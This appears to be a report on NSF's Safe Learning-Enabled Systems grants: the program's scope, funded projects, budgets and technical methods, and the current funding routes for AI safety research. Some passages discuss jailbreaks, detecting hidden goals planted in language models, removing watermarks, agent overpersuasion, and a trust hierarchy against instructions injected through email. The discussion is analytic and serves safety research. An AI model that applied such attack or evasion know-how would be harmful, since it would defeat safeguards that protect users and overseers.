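The exclusion of adversaries is harder to explain on safety grounds, since an attacked car can kill people just as a badly designed one can. NSF already had a standing program for security research and may have wanted to avoid overlap. Lack of interest at Open Philanthropy was probably not the reason, since its own later *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research listed adversarial machine learning first among its topics. By then the program's researchers were also starting to look beyond the exclusion. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the announcement of their 2025 meeting, listed "to broaden the scope" of the program among the meeting's purposes, and one of the four working groups dealt with attacks and defenses.

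### Four proposals tested against the text

**A more accurate medical classifier.** A team wants to raise the accuracy of a program that looks for cancer in scans from 90% to 94%. This is out of scope, because any gain in safety would be a by-product of accuracy. The more accurate program might not even be safer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show cancer. The old program misses 5 cancers and raises 95 false alarms, for a total of 100 errors. The new one misses 10 cancers and raises 50 false alarms, so it makes 60 errors but overlooks twice as many cancers. To bring the project into scope, the team could design a program that refers doubtful scans to a doctor, prove a limit on the share of cancers it misses, and test whether the limit still holds at a hospital with different scanners.

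A project on stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards, was out of scope, however rigorous, because the user is an adversary. A project to keep a chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose of medicine when a parent mistypes a child's weight could qualify, because the typo is not an attack and NSF listed reliability under human error as a form of safety. Some of the same techniques might work for both problems. A project could also search for worst cases if the adversary was only a testing device. In the first round, NSF funded a project that generates rare but realistic "adversarial scenarios" to find faults in self-driving software.

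**A verified safety monitor for a drone** fits almost perfectly, as the bridge example shows. The main risk is that the team proves something about the monitor alone and forgets the camera the monitor relies on. The team would also have to show that the method applies beyond one drone and, for a Synergy grant, demonstrate the monitor in flight.

A search inside a language model for unintended goals is in scope, because NSF named unintended objectives, the inspection of learned models and general-purpose models, but it is hard to fit into the required format. Suppose the team has a detector that finds 90% of the goals that researchers deliberately plant in test models and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If one model in 100 had such a goal, a model that passed the test would have about a 0.1% chance of having one. But nobody knows how often such goals arise by accident, and planted goals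 may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the team can't justify that figure for a real model.

The team also needs an end-to-end property, and a detector alone prevents nothing. It could define the system as a language model that handles refunds, the detector, and a rule that suspends the model when the detector raises an alarm. The safety property could then limit how often the whole system pays out money without authorization. That proposal could meet all four requirements, but it is narrower than the team's original project. A more open question, like the one Wattenberg and Viégas were to study at Harvard, would be hard to fit under a heading such as Safety Plan. An alignment researcher with an eligible subject could therefore still lose to a robotics team whose usual way of working already fit the required proposal structure.

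### What $800,000 buys

Most of the money in a university grant pays for people, often PhD students. NSF set no limit on overhead. The figures below are assumptions, and a PI should replace them with local ones.

This example budget assumes an overhead rate of 55%. A student's pay and benefits cost $45,000 a year, and tuition costs another $20,000, on which universities usually charge no overhead. One student-year costs $45,000 × 1.55 + $20,000 = $89,750. The PI takes one month of summer salary each year, at $20,000 with benefits, and the team spends $15,000 a year on travel and small purchases, including the annual meeting that NSF told teams to budget for. With overhead, these cost $162,750 over three years. That leaves $637,250 of an $800,000 grant, enough for about 7.1 student-years. The university would receive roughly $233,000 in overhead, 29% of the grant.

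| Change to the assumptions | Student-years from $800,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 |
| Overhead of 65% | 6.6 |
| A second PI, with the same summer salary | 6.1 |
| An extra $40,000 a year for computing | 5.0 |
| The university waives tuition | 9.1 |

Seven student-years would support two students for all three years and a third student for one. A PhD in computer science often takes five years or more, so the PI would need other money to support any of them until they graduate. A team that proves properties of small controllers can manage with a few ordinary machines, but one that studies large language models might have to give up two student-years to pay for computing, unless it can get computing time free elsewhere.

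## Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: what was funded and what came of it

In October 2023 NSF announced the first grants from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. It had planned for at most nine projects and $10 million.

NSF listed the projects without their individual budgets, but the total equals eight Foundation grants and three Synergy grants at their maximum amounts (8 × $800,000 + 3 × $1.5 million = $10.9 million). If that was the split, NSF funded three more small projects than it had planned and one fewer large one. One Synergy grant went to a University of Pennsylvania team that is teaching a robot to cook, according to the ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. Another went to a project that Arizona State University shares with Michigan and Ohio State. Arizona State's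 award, *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, is for $750,000 over four years, and only Synergy grants could last that long.

### The 2023 projects by subject

Several of the teams work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Universities | What the team set out to do | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Monitor self-driving cars and home robots, and step in when needed | Robots and vehicles |
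| Virginia | Stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic situations | Robots and vehicles |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Verify autonomous systems in uncertain environments | Robots and vehicles |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Keep power systems safe during rare events | Power grids |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes | Control |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Balance safety against the need to explore and learn | Control |
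| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Add safety guarantees to reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Pennsylvania | Train a robot from precise specifications | Reinforcement learning |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike the training data | Unfamiliar data |
| Harvard | Build checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Generative AI |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verify and enforce limits on what generative models produce | Generative AI |

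Eight of the 11 projects concern robots, vehicles, power grids, or the control and learning methods behind them. Two concern generative AI, and one concerns unfamiliar data.

Some of these projects could fit in other categories. NSF's summary of the Michigan project doesn't mention a machine, and companies also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, so a stricter count would be seven instead of eight. The Wisconsin methods could protect a car, a medical classifier or a chatbot. NSF's summary of the UCLA project doesn't mention language models either, but Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA later gave a talk for the program on "sequential generative models". Language models are one example, since they produce text piece by piece.

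The scope rules suited robotics, but the tally isn't enough to determine how much they mattered. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, only six months before the first deadline, so perhaps few people had a rigorous plan for language models ready to submit. Knowing the subjects of the rejected proposals would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### The 2024 projects

The best guide to the second round is the agenda of the February 2025 workshop, where the ASSET Center listed 21 short talks by grantees. Eleven match projects from 2023, and the table below lists the other ten. One of those ten is Berkeley's, which may belong to a 2023 project because Berkeley took part in two that year. That leaves nine or ten projects from 2024.

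This reconstruction may be incomplete. The Princeton team from 2023 gave no short talk, so a team from 2024 could be missing for the same reason.

| Universities | Project | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, Cornell | Combining two approaches to machine learning for safe control | Control |
| Southern California | Safety of teams of learning-enabled machines | Robots and vehicles |
| New Hampshire | Robots that learn from demonstrations to help older people at home | Robots and vehicles |
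| Oregon State, Texas at Austin, Massachusetts Amherst | Robots whose norms match those of their designers | Robots and vehicles |
| Purdue | Testing and repairing self-driving software | Robots and vehicles |
| Utah | Learning safely what people want | Reinforcement learning |
| Illinois | Neural networks for connected data, such as payments between accounts | Unfamiliar or faulty data |
| Ohio State | Safety when people adapt to a model's decisions | Decisions about people |
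| Illinois | Editing large pretrained models | Large pretrained models |
| Berkeley (possibly a 2023 project) | Learning the limits of safe operation from data | Control |

The known grants are smaller than the 2023 average. The Illinois project on connected data received $800,000 (Adams, 2024, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*). Daniel Brown's grant at the University of Utah was $439,425, according to Brown's CV. Georgia Tech received $400,000 for its part of the joint project (Georgia Tech, *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*). That project and the Purdue one run from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO.

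If NSF spent all of the planned $20 million, it had $9.1 million left for the second round. Nine Foundation grants would cost at most $7.2 million. So either some of the nine were Synergy grants, the list is missing projects, or NSF didn't spend the full amount.

Language models do not seem to have become more prominent. Only one of the nine or ten projects is about large pretrained models, compared with two projects on generative AI in 2023. At the workshop, none of the 21 short talks had "language model" or "LLM" in its title, while six of the 21 posters did. But not all the posters were by grantees, so they are better evidence of where the field was going than of what NSF had paid for.

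The vocabulary of alignment did gain ground, mostly applied to robots. In *No Bad Surprises*, Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025) gave the example of a self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones. They wanted a formal design process that reduces such surprises by bringing the agent's social and ethical norms closer to what its designers expect.

Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, addresses the alignment problem, or how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. Brown starts from the premise that objectives are hard to specify and human input is messy. One way to get a guarantee despite this is to keep many guesses about the person's goal instead of one. Suppose a home robot has watched its owner clear the table, and 100 equally likely goals would explain what it saw. Stacking the good glasses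 is fine under 93 of them and a serious mistake under the other seven. A robot that follows one of the 93 will stack the glasses, while a robot that must be right under at least 95 will leave them alone or ask. The guarantee depends on the owner's real goal being among the 100, which is hard to check for a robot and much harder for a general-purpose assistant.

The Ohio State project studies distribution shift that the model itself causes. For example, a bank's model might learn that people with two credit cards repay their loans more reliably. If applicants heard of this and took out a second card, having two cards would soon stop predicting repayment. Zhang (2025), in *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, described this as a loop in which people supply the data for a model and then change in response to its decisions. One of Zhang's examples was a study of how people in Colombia manipulated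 their eligibility for social welfare. A test on old data would miss the problem because those data come from people who had not yet been exposed to the model's decisions.

The Illinois team on connected data studies graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) defined safety as assured performance against two hazards, disturbances in the data and shifts between datasets. In Adams' article, Tong used fraud detection as an example. The records contain errors and unreported frauds, and fraudsters change their behavior to evade the detector. The program excluded securing systems against adversaries, which would include these fraudsters, but Tong treated their change in behavior as a shift in the data, which was in scope. For applicants, this precedent suggests that the exclusion left room for projects that treated the effects of an attacker's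 behavior as a statistical problem.

### How the guarantees work

Anyone can search NSF's public repository of papers by award number. For example, a search for award 2417075 returns records of work on multi-agent systems, probably from the Southern California project. Such a match is weak evidence of what a grant achieved, since many academic papers credit several funders. The kinds of guarantee the researchers produced, and the assumptions each one depends on, are more informative.

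**Control.** At the workshop, the Berkeley group presented a way to compute a region of safe operation from recorded data. The input is a margin *l(x)*, which is positive when the system's present state *x* is acceptable. A car can be clear of a wall and still be going too fast to stop, so the researchers compute a value *V(x)*, the smallest margin the system will have from now on under the best possible control. The safe region is the set of states where *V(x)* ≥ 0.

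For a car that drives straight at a wall, this calculation is short. If the car is *d* meters away, moves at speed *v* and can brake at a rate of *a*, then

*V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

At 10 meters per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 meters per second every second, the car needs 10 meters to stop, so it is safe with 11 meters of clear road ahead but not with 9.

The calculation is harder for aircraft, and their exact equations of motion are often unknown. The standard method computes how fast the best control *u* could improve the value *V*, which is the maximum of ∇*V* · *f(x, u)*, where *f* describes how the system moves. *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) replaced *f* with the set of motions possible in each state and built the safe region directly from recorded trajectories. One of its examples shows an aircraft's airspeed and flight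 path angle, from near hover to cruise.

The guarantee depends on the bounds on those motions being accurate. If the car's brakes are 20% weaker than the data suggest, it needs 12.5 meters to stop and will crash from the 11-meter position that the method classified as safe. The standard calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has a trillion points, so nobody can apply the calculation directly to the billions of numbers inside a language model. And a language model has no obvious *l(x)*, because there is no agreed formula for how close a conversation is to going wrong.

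The Illinois and South Carolina project, which Tucker described for the University of Illinois, has "guaranteed tubes" in its title. A tube is a zone around the planned path that the machine provably stays inside. If the tube has a radius of 40 centimeters and the planner keeps the path 50 centimeters from every obstacle, the machine can't hit anything, provided it fits in the remaining 10 centimeters. Here too the proof requires a limit on disturbances, such as a maximum strength for gusts of wind.

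The Pennsylvania and Berkeley team separated the hazards that designers can list in advance from those they can't. The GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* promises safety against the listed hazards at the design stage. The system is supposed to detect and adapt to the others in use, but safety against those is promised only "when possible".

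**Reinforcement learning.** Pennsylvania's kitchen robot has to cook pasta and set a table. The team planned a language for writing the task in logic, with pictures to show the robot things such as what boiling water looks like. It also planned methods to warn the robot of uncertainty, monitoring while the robot works, and stress tests to find failures in the laboratory before they happen in a home. Finally, the team planned to evaluate the robot in simulation and in a mock kitchen.

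The word "conformal" in the project's title refers to a statistical method for putting a reliable error margin on almost any model. Suppose the robot estimates the water level in a pot from camera images. The team runs 99 trials, measures the error in each, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 95th as its margin. In a new trial, the error has at least a 95% chance of staying within that margin, however bad the camera model is, though a worse model makes the margin wider.

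The mathematics holds only if the new trial resembles the old ones, so that all 100 could have come in any order. A new kitchen with different lighting breaks this condition. Learning can break it too, because a robot that moves differently sees different things. Long tasks are also harder to cover. If a recipe has 20 steps and each may go wrong 5% of the time, the method alone can't rule out an error in every attempt. To keep the risk for the whole recipe below 5%, the team could hold each step to 0.25%, but it would then need at least 399 trials per step instead of 19.

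The Michigan project uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system predicts the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. This matters for safety because steady driving and fast driving with an occasional crash can earn the same average reward. Researchers on the Nebraska and Augusta project are developing a logic for statements about behavior over time, such as "the car stays clear of the wall for the next five seconds". The abstract on the grant-listing website FindGrants describes tools that give both a yes-or-no answer and a numerical measure of safety. The team planned to test them on small-scale self-driving race cars and in a simulator.

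**Unfamiliar data.** The Wisconsin team wants to detect when a system in use receives inputs that differ from its training data. A simple detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If the team sets the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs exceed it, the team can guarantee a false alarm rate of about 5% on similar inputs. It can't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because those can differ from the training data in any way.

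A detector can do better if it also learns from data gathered in use. These data are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs,

*P*(in use) = (1 − π) × *P*(familiar) + π × *P*(unfamiliar),

where π is the unknown share of unfamiliar ones. For a car trained in California and sold in Minnesota, the mixture would include snow. Nobody has to label the snowy images. The detector can compare the mixture with the training data and find what is new. The weak point is that it learns about the surprises that have already happened, so snow teaches it little about a flooded road. The idea doesn't depend on the type of model and could be used on a language model's questions or answers.

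**Generative AI.** Hanlin Zhang of Harvard gave a talk called "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that lets someone with the key recognize the text as machine-made. A strong watermark is one that nobody can remove without spoiling the text.

The argument against strong watermarks is roughly that an attacker can remove one by making small random changes to a watermarked essay, keeping only those that leave it as good. After enough changes, the resulting essay no longer depends on the original, and the watermark's pattern is gone. The attacker doesn't need the key or even the name of the watermark the company used, but does need a way to judge quality and a way to make changes that often preserve it and can eventually lead to almost any other good essay. Both get easier as models improve, since a second model can judge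 and rewrite the text. If the argument is right, a law that relied on watermarks to identify all AI-written text would fail against anyone who made the effort to remove them, although a watermark could still catch careless users.

This result is more useful than many positive ones because other researchers can learn from it what not to promise. Like Tong's example, it is about an attacker.

The Illinois project on large pretrained models starts from the fact that companies often adapt one model to several tasks. Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, wrote the difference between the adapted and the original parameters as a task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ(original). A merged model adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the original:

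θ(merged) = θ(original) + Σ αᵢτᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are not negative and add up to 1.

The tasks can interfere with each other. If one task requires raising a parameter by 0.4 and another requires lowering it by 0.4, combining the changes with equal weights cancels them. *Localize-and-Stitch*, a paper from the same group by He, Hu and colleagues, reduced this interference by finding the roughly 1% of parameters that hold the essential skill for each task. If those regions were distributed at random, two of them would share only about 0.01% of the model's parameters.

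*Better Performance From Merged Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the scores. The tests include ones on general knowledge, science and whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Model | Merged with Localize-and-Stitch | Merged with another method | Separate models, one per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (text), average of three tests | 36.7% | 34.4% | 41.1% |
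| CLIP (images), average of eight tasks | 79.9% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

The method beat simple averaging on text and roughly tied with a rival method on images, but separate models did clearly better on both. According to the article, the researchers did not compare merging with training one model on all the tasks together. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so it is hard to tell from these scores whether the method would work on a model people use today.

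The connection to safety is also still indirect. If researchers can find where a model stores a skill, they might be able to remove a dangerous one without damaging the others. But these scores mostly measure ability, and judged on them alone, the paper looks like the kind of general machine learning work that the program was supposed to exclude. The paper shares its subject and researchers with the NSF project, but that doesn't prove the grant paid for it.

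### The agenda from the 2025 workshop

About 80 people took part in the workshop, including six NSF staff, one researcher from IBM and one from the software company Galois. The participant list has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The resulting agenda therefore mostly reflects the views of professors.

Alur and colleagues wanted safety to be as central a goal as accuracy in the design of learning algorithms. They argued that this would take four groups of researchers who seldom work together. Specialists in how people use AI would find out which guarantees people need. Theorists would design algorithms that can provide those guarantees, builders of large models would implement the algorithms, and experts in formal methods would check the results.

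Some of their proposals extend the program's original approach. They asked for specification languages that can combine absolute rules, such as "never exceed the speed limit", with statistical ones, such as "brake smoothly on 99% of trips". They wanted benchmarks that change over time, because a fixed test doesn't account for changes in the world. They also warned that engineers who plan for exaggerated worst cases can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe, like a self-driving car that stops on a motorway for every plastic bag.

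The participants also proposed research on language models and agents. They wanted to guarantee that the commands an AI agent sends to other software are safe, but said they did not know whether this is feasible. They asked how groups of agents might resist "overpersuasion", in which one agent convinces the others of something false, and whether models that reason at length are easier or harder to attack. Another topic was monitoring, which is difficult because the right answer isn't available while the system is running.

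Alur and colleagues saw interpretability as useful to both defenders and attackers. A researcher who finds the internal "circuit" that activates a harmful behavior could use it to build a defense, and an attacker could use it to trigger the behavior more precisely. Alur and colleagues also noted that some existing studies cover only toy examples, and that findings may not carry over from one model to another. The work still requires experts, they added, and they asked how a doctor or an engineer might use such tools on their own systems.

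The report is still a good list of open questions, and its sections on agents have become more relevant. It is less useful for deciding what to fund, because it contains no ranking of the problems, no cost estimates, and no assessment of which of the program's projects had made progress.

### Why the program stopped after two rounds

NSF had planned only two rounds, which is enough to explain why the program ended. A third would have required a new solicitation and new money, either from NSF's partners or from its own budget. Alur and colleagues may have hoped for one, since in 2025 they wrote of "the first two iterations" of the call.

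Neither the workshop report nor NSF's announcements assess whether the program worked. The Potomac Officers Club quoted Michael Littman, then the director of the NSF division involved, praising "some really fantastic proposals", but that was before the second deadline. Assessing the program would require estimating what the same professors would have worked on without the money. Someone could use NSF's review scores to identify teams that narrowly missed out, then compare their later publications with those of funded teams. Such a comparison would still be early, because many of the grants run until 2027.

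Whether the program was a good use of Open Philanthropy's money depends on what Open Philanthropy wanted from it. It described its $5 million as support for research on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems, and nearly all of the projects fit that description. But the grant was part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and only three of the 20 or so projects identified here are about generative AI or large pretrained models. Even if each of the three received the Synergy maximum, they cost $4.5 million in total, which is less than Open Philanthropy contributed. If the aim was to fund work on the models that worried it most, the program was an expensive way to do so. The program looks better if the aim was to interest control theorists and verification experts in AI safety, since some of them may later work on language models.

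In its own 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy said it wanted safety techniques for language-model agents near human level and techniques that could scale to superintelligence. These aims are very different from the NSF-funded work on drones and power grids, but the difference doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was disappointed with NSF.

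## Applying through the standing programs in computing, security and formal methods

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems stopped accepting proposals in January 2024, and safety researchers now mostly apply to programs that cover a whole field of computing. These standing programs run every year and are much larger. NSF plans to spend up to $280 million a year through the main one, Future Computing Research. If 4% of that went to safety projects, they would receive more than the $10.9 million NSF awarded in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

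### What is open in December 2026

On August 17, 2026, NSF released 12 funding notices worth over $1.5 billion in total, listed in its *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026). Most of the money is for fields other than computing. Five notices are for mathematics and the physical sciences, four are for engineering, and there is one each for biology, the geosciences and computing. NSF encouraged researchers to request up to five years of support where the science justifies it, and to make more use of its short-term grants for testing new ideas quickly.

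The computing notice, NSF's *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (2026), is for large teams planning at least ten years ahead. It replaces only the previous Expeditions solicitation. NSF's suggested topics include mathematical theories of how systems learn and "can be interpreted", so a team that studies the inner workings of models could argue that its work fits, although safety, robustness and trust are not among the topics.

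That team would have to wait, because the required preliminary proposals were due on December 2, 2026, and the next ones are due in December 2028. NSF tells applicants to plan for a start about 19 months after the preliminary deadline, so a project proposed for the 2026 deadline would begin around July 2028. A plan to study one language model would probably be out of date by then. Only universities can lead a project. A nonprofit that does computing research can join as a subawardee, and a company can take part only at its own expense.

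Most safety applicants should look at two older solicitations that are still open.

| Program | Largest award | Planned spending | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expeditions in Computing | $15 million over 7 years | $60 million every two years, for 2 to 4 projects | December 2028 (preliminary proposals) |
| Future Computing Research | $1 million over 4 years | $280 million a year | February 4, 2027 |
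| Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace | $1.2 million over 4 years | $60 million a year | January 25, 2027 |

The 2027 dates are targets. NSF accepts proposals at any time, but one submitted after the target date may miss a review panel. There is little funding for projects of a few million dollars, since NSF has archived its separate call for projects that span two or more core computing programs.

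### The main computing program

In July 2025 NSF merged the CISE core programs, Cyber-Physical Systems, and Smart and Connected Communities into Future Computing Research (Future CoRe), according to NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025). The program has 11 branches, from the theory of algorithms to human-computer interaction, and applicants put the initials of the closest branch at the start of their proposal titles. NSF expects to make 400 to 600 awards a year, which would average about $470,000 to $700,000 each if it spends the full budget. A typical project gets $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years.

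None of the 11 short descriptions in the solicitation mentions safety or trust. NSF's web pages on the branches are more detailed, and those on cyber-physical systems and software explicitly invite work on assuring AI. The page on core AI research, *Robust Intelligence (RI)*, has no such invitation and, despite its name, covers learning, vision, language and reasoning in general without mentioning safety or resistance to attack.

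A study of whether models develop hidden aims would probably go to Robust Intelligence, where it would compete with proposals on computer vision and translation. The proposal would be stronger if the PI framed it as a study of why a model trained toward one objective sometimes pursues another in a new situation, because that question about learning can interest a reviewer who has never worried about advanced AI. The team may then drift toward versions of the question that are easy to publish but have little to do with the danger of hidden aims.

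NSF also removed all the extra review criteria when it created Future CoRe. A careful plan for establishing safety therefore helps a Future CoRe proposal only if reviewers see it as a contribution to knowledge or a benefit to society, whereas in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems it counted in a proposal's favor by itself. However, Future CoRe applicants with open-ended questions don't have to fit them under headings designed for systems such as drones.

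Nonprofits can apply, and NSF sets no restrictions on who may be PI. A person can take part in at most two Future CoRe proposals in any 12-month period, and NSF returns any others without review. If a project fits two branches, the PI can name both in the title, and program officers will consider a joint review.

### Attacks and defenses

NSF's security program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), deals mainly with adversaries, which NSF excluded from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In SaTC's tenth year, NSF made about 200 research awards through the program, bringing the total to over 3,800. Its successor, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, lists "adversarial machine learning and other attacks on AI systems themselves" among its topics. The federal grants website, in an entry updated in October 2026, lists SaTC 2.0 as open (NSF, 2024), but NSF has stopped accepting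 education proposals.

Every research proposal must state what kind of trust it addresses and describe a specific risk, malicious intent or threat. A team that wants to stop jailbreaks, for example, would need to be more specific than "making chatbots safer." It could assume an attacker who can send 10,000 prompts but cannot see the model's parameters, and who wants instructions for making a poison. Reviewers can then judge whether the assumptions are realistic and whether the planned tests match them. NSF prefers principles that hold up against strong attackers who adapt to the defense, and it gives lower priority to fixes for a single system.

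Projects that mainly develop attacks are out of scope. A team that wants to find new jailbreaks therefore needs to spend a good part of the project on defenses, or on measuring how well existing defenses work.

Work on hidden aims in AI models is a borderline case. If someone planted the aim by tampering with the training data, the project clearly fits because there is an attacker. If the aim arose by accident, the PI could argue that the model itself is the threat, a view some alignment researchers hold. A security expert on the panel might not accept that argument, and NSF sends work without "malicious or deceptive threats" to its other computing programs.

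The eligibility rules for senior team members are stricter than in Future CoRe. Each must hold a tenured or tenure-track position, or a full-time paid post in research or teaching, at an eligible US organization. Proposals with budgets above $600,000 also need a collaboration plan and a plan for bringing underrepresented groups into computing. NSF dropped both requirements from Future CoRe, so applicants should ask whether they still apply here.

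One recent grant of up to $508,000 supports a project on language models until July 2030, though NSF's published abstract does not identify the program. The researchers want to adapt large models to new tasks without losing what they already do well, and to train language models to correct themselves when a jailbreak starts to work. They also plan to study AI agents built from several parts. For example, an agent that reads email and can send money should give its owner's instructions more weight than a sentence in a stranger's message. The researchers call this ordering a trust hierarchy and want formal guarantees that the agent follows it.

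### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

NSF's largest early investment in this subject was the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which received $9.98 million over five years from October 2018. According to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, it was the headline award among more than 225 new security projects worth $78.2 million in total, so it received about an eighth of the money. Patrick McDaniel, who wanted "a new science of safe machine learning", led the center at Penn State, with partners at Stanford, Berkeley, Wisconsin, Virginia and UC San Diego.

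NSF's *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems* describes how the center divided the problem by point of attack. One group of researchers studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained model fail. Another studied attackers who corrupt the training data. The rest of the work covered the abuse of AI, such as fake videos, and the theft of models through queries.

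McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues (2022), in *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, highlighted three results, the first of which concerns how realistic attacks are. Most research on adversarial examples used photographs, where an attacker can change any pixel, but the entries in a record of network traffic have to be consistent with each other. For instance, a connection can't have sent ten packets and zero bytes. The researchers found that up to 80% of the adversarial examples from leading attacks broke such rules, and that enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy. Earlier tests had therefore overstated the danger in such fields, though some danger remains because an attacker who knows the rules can search for examples that obey them.

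The second result is a method for detecting strange inputs without labeled examples of attacks. It statistically tests whether the activity in each layer of a network differs from what ordinary inputs produce, then combines the tests from all the layers.

The third is a theorem about how much data a robust model needs, for simple classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. It considers a classifier that learns from *n* examples, each consisting of *d* numbers. If the gap between the classes is barely wide enough to allow a robust boundary, the ordinary error can shrink like 1/*n*, but the error under attack shrinks no faster than *d*/*n*. With 1,000 numbers per example, robustness could take roughly 1,000 times as much data. If the gap is much wider than the attacker's changes, robustness no longer requires this extra data, which is encouraging for problems with clearly distinct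 classes. However, nobody has shown that large neural networks behave the same way.

Defenses from this period have generally not held up. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by designing an attack for each one. Most of the defenses' inventors had tried this themselves, but not hard enough. Tramèr acknowledged an NSF award and a gift from Open Philanthropy. The award's number is close to that of Penn State's grant for the center, and Tramèr was then a student of Dan Boneh, the center's co-leader at Stanford. The center therefore probably paid for part of this work, in which case some of its most useful results showed that other researchers' defenses failed.

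Adversarial robustness remains an open problem, and NSF has made it one of the three subjects of AI Forge. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning helped build the field. The center reported more than 50 publications on a poster, and McDaniel and colleagues listed a new IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, planned for 2023, among its contributions. They also listed the "lack of strong provable guarantees" as one of the challenges the center set out to meet. Such guarantees would end the cycle of defenses and attacks, at least for the attacks they cover.

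### Proofs about neural networks

Until recently, the obvious NSF program for funding such proofs was *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*. Formal methods use logic and mathematics to specify what a system must do and to prove that it does so. NSF planned to spend $10.5 million a year on the program, including about nine research grants of up to $1 million. Each team needed an expert in formal methods and an expert in another area of computing, such as machine learning, and had to advance both subjects. Applying an existing proof tool to a new network or protecting a system against one specific attack was not enough.

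NSF has archived the program, whose last listed deadline was in February 2026, and has not named a successor. The nearest open route is *Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF)*, a branch of Future CoRe that supports new formal techniques for AI and autonomous systems. SHF doesn't require applicants to pair experts, which makes it easier to apply. But a verification expert working alone may choose properties that are convenient to prove but that no user needs.

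**A small example.** Suppose an insulin pump has two glucose sensors, and a tiny neural network scores how far their readings disagree. The pump stops if the score exceeds 0.3. The readings *x₁* and *x₂* are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network has two hidden neurons:

*h₁* = max(0, *x₁* − *x₂*)

*h₂* = max(0, *x₂* − *x₁*)

score = *h₁* + *h₂*

The team wants to prove that the pump never stops as long as both readings are between 0.4 and 0.6. This range is the input region, and "score ≤ 0.3" is the property. Testing can't prove this because the region contains infinitely many pairs of readings.

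The quickest method is to work out the range of each neuron separately. The readings differ by at most 0.2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2, and the score is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. This is above 0.3, so the proof fails. The bound is too high because it allows for both neurons reaching 0.2 at once, which can't happen.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x₁* is at least as large as *x₂*, then *h₂* is zero and the score is *x₁* − *x₂*, which is at most 0.2. The other case is the same with the readings swapped. The score therefore never exceeds 0.2 in the region, so the property holds.

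Each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons can produce up to about a million cases, and 100 can produce up to about 10³⁰. The number of these neurons usually grows with the size of the network and the size of the input region.

Modern tools avoid much of the splitting by drawing a straight line above each neuron's output. In this example, the difference *z* = *x₁* − *x₂* lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over that range, *h₁* is never more than 0.5*z* + 0.1, and *h₂* is never more than −0.5*z* + 0.1. When the tool adds the two lines, *z* cancels, giving a limit of 0.2 without splitting into cases. The lines are useful because they preserve the two neurons' shared dependence on *z*. In a deep network the lines fit less well and the errors build up from layer to layer, so the tool still has to split the neurons that matter most.

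### The largest verified models

One of the largest networks with any proof of this kind has 105.8 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2. It plans logistics for Airbus's Beluga cargo aircraft, assigning jigs, which hold aircraft parts, to flights and storage racks. In *Veriphi* (2026), researchers used a verification tool of the same name to try to prove that changing a planning problem's details by up to 5%, as a delay might, would not upset the model's plan. They succeeded for four of the ten problems they tested.

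Ten problems are a small sample, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Each proof also covers only the neighborhood of one problem. The average check took 2.6 seconds. Even a huge network can be easy to check over a tiny region, and a small one can be impossible to check over a large region, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty.

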